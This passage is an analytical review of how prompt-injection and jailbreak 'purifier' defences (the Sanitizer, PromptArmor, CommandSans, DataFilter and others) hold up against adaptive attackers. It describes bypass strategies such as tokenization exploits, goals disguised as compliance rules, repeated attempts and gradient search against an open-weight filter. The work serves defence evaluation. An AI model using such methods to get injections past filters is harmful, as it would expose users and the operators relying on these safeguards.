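Both purifiers did far worse than the static first stage suggested. But 72 of PromptArmor's 75.5 points came from fixed templates. These exploit a general weakness of defences that look for suspicious passages, and they needed no case-by-case adjustment to PromptArmor. PromptArmor's result therefore mainly shows how narrow AgentDojo's stock attacks are.

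The Sanitizer's result depends more on adaptation than PromptArmor's. Stage 3 broke the Sanitizer in 20% of the cases it had withstood until then, and PromptArmor in 12.5%. The lower figure does not show that PromptArmor is stronger at that stage, because its remaining cases were the hardest to break.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the Sanitizer shows "strong robustness" and that bypassing it takes a much more capable attacker. Their comparison with PromptArmor supports the claim about attacker capability, although they could not fully reproduce PromptArmor's published results, and their version may be weaker than the original. The claim of strong robustness is doubtful. If each template was tried once, no case was attacked more than 18 times. The search by Nasr and colleagues had up to 800 attempts, and it typically needed 58 to find its first success against GPT-5 Mini without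 a defence. With a similar number of attempts, the Sanitizer's ASR could be well above 30%.

The test is also small and covers only one environment, Slack. The printed margins of error are consistent with two runs of about 100 cases each. This is enough to distinguish 30% from 75.5%, but not to estimate the Sanitizer's ASR in other environments. The choice of Slack matters because an undefended GPT-4o is most vulnerable there.

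### Human attackers against CommandSans

Das and colleagues invited expert attackers to beat CommandSans, which deletes instructions addressed to an AI. The target was a simple agent that could read, search and send email. An attacker could plant one email before the user asked the agent to summarise messages about a bank. The attacker tried to make the agent either send the summary to an outsider or send a particular message.

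The attackers had the source code but not the classifier's parameters. After each attempt, they saw what the agent had done and what CommandSans had removed from their email. They could also switch the defence off while developing an attack. Few purifiers have been tested against attackers with this much access.

The attack success rate was 34.37% without a defence and 2.82% with CommandSans. These percentages correspond to 122 and 10 successes out of 355, which suggests that the researchers ran the same submissions with and without the purifier. The successful attacks against CommandSans used only two strategies. One exploited how the classifier splits words into tokens, and the other presented the attacker's goal as a set of compliance rules instead of a direct instruction.

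The 2.82% counts submissions, so it cannot be compared with the Sanitizer's 30%, which counts cases. The two published examples of successful attacks together achieved both of the attackers' aims. If the contest were scored by aims achieved, as Nasr and colleagues scored theirs by scenario, CommandSans would have an ASR of 100%, but that figure also means little because there were only two aims. Experts did beat CommandSans in the contest, though they needed many attempts.

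After the contest, Das and colleagues trained the extended version, partly to resist the tokenization attacks, and report an ASR of 1.69% for it. That is 6 out of 355, so they probably reran the old submissions. That would be a static test of the extended version, since nobody had written those emails to attack it. They say that it stops every tokenization attack that had worked before, and that the compliance-rule strategy had succeeded only once. They do not explain the other five successes. Some emails that the first version had blocked may have got past the second.

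### Ten attempts against a layered defence

Bayoumi and colleagues tested jailbreaks on two small open-weight models, with 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. Their layered defence puts delimiters around the user's message, adds a safety reminder, and has the target check its own answer in a fresh context before releasing it. None of this removes anything from the prompt, so the defence is not a purifier. Its results do show how much a few more attempts can matter:

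| Target | Defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | layered | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The two targets are similar in size and both have public parameters, but with the same defence, one was almost four times as vulnerable as the other. This may be partly because each target judges its own answers.

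Most of the increase came from repeated attempts rather than learning from the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defence, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it was told only that each attempt had failed. The difference is small enough to be chance. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on 64% of requests. The actual figure was 45%, which suggests that the defence protects some requests much better than others.

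In the same study, paraphrasing by Mistral 7B lowered the static ASR only from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen and from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues did not test it adaptively because they reserved adaptive tests for the strongest defences. An early version of their own defence applied paraphrasing and delimiters only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, so these were not purified, and they accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

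### Are higher costs for attackers enough?

A defence that can be beaten may still be worth having if beating it takes effort. Bayoumi and colleagues say they aim to make attacks harder, not impossible, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues defend the Sanitizer in similar terms. Even Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The argument is sound as far as it goes. Suppose that a share λ of attackers adapt to the defence and the rest use stock attacks. Then:

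ASR = (1 − λ) × static ASR + λ × adaptive ASR

With the Slack results and λ = 10%, the ASR is 3% for the Sanitizer and about 15% for PromptArmor. With λ = 50%, these rates rise to 15% and about 42%. A purifier that makes adaptation difficult should also reduce λ, because some attackers will give up or choose an easier victim.

The number of queries before the first success gives an estimate of how much effort an attacker needs to adapt. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out scenarios that the search never beat, so they understate PIGuard's effect. Still, someone could type 46 attempts by hand. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card. This much effort might deter a casual jailbreaker, but not a criminal who expects to steal money. An attacker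 can also reuse a working injection on many victims, which reduces the effort per victim.

A real attacker may not know that there is a purifier, but hiding a defence helped only modestly in these tests. With Llama 3.3 70B as the target, the attack success rate against MELON was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. The contestants who beat every challenge had not been told which defences they faced, or whether there were any.

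In all of these tests, however, the attacker could keep trying against the real system. Hiding the purifier should help more when attackers cannot do this, as with a company's internal agent that outsiders cannot query. They would have to practise on a similar system and hope the attack carried over. Bayoumi and colleagues tested the jailbreaks that had beaten a defended Qwen on Llama behind the same defence, and only 7% worked. That is encouraging, though it comes from two small models and one attempt per prompt. Secrecy protects a public assistant much less, because an attacker can open an account and practise on the product itself.

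Against persistent attackers, a check that text cannot influence may be worth more than keeping the defence secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their default safety settings, revealed everything within ten rounds. Only a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits secrets that a program can recognise, but it would not detect that an injection had changed the time of a meeting.

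Most purifiers have no comparable check behind them. Datta and colleagues argue that a defence that relies on a second language model becomes vulnerable once attackers can optimise against that model. PromptArmor, the Sanitizer and DataFilter all rely on a second model. Datta and colleagues' own purifier, SONAR, depends on a model that scores how sentences relate to each other, and an attacker could try to optimise against that too.

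DataFilter's main tests leave out optimisation-based attacks such as GCG, and Wang and colleagues accept that the most sophisticated attacks may beat it. The closed models they expect it to protect are harder to attack this way, but DataFilter is an open-weight model. An attacker can download it and use its gradients to look for injections that survive filtering, without access to the closed target. The surviving text would still have to persuade the target, which the attacker could test with ordinary queries. DataFilter's low ASRs therefore describe its performance against attackers who do not optimise their injections against the filter.
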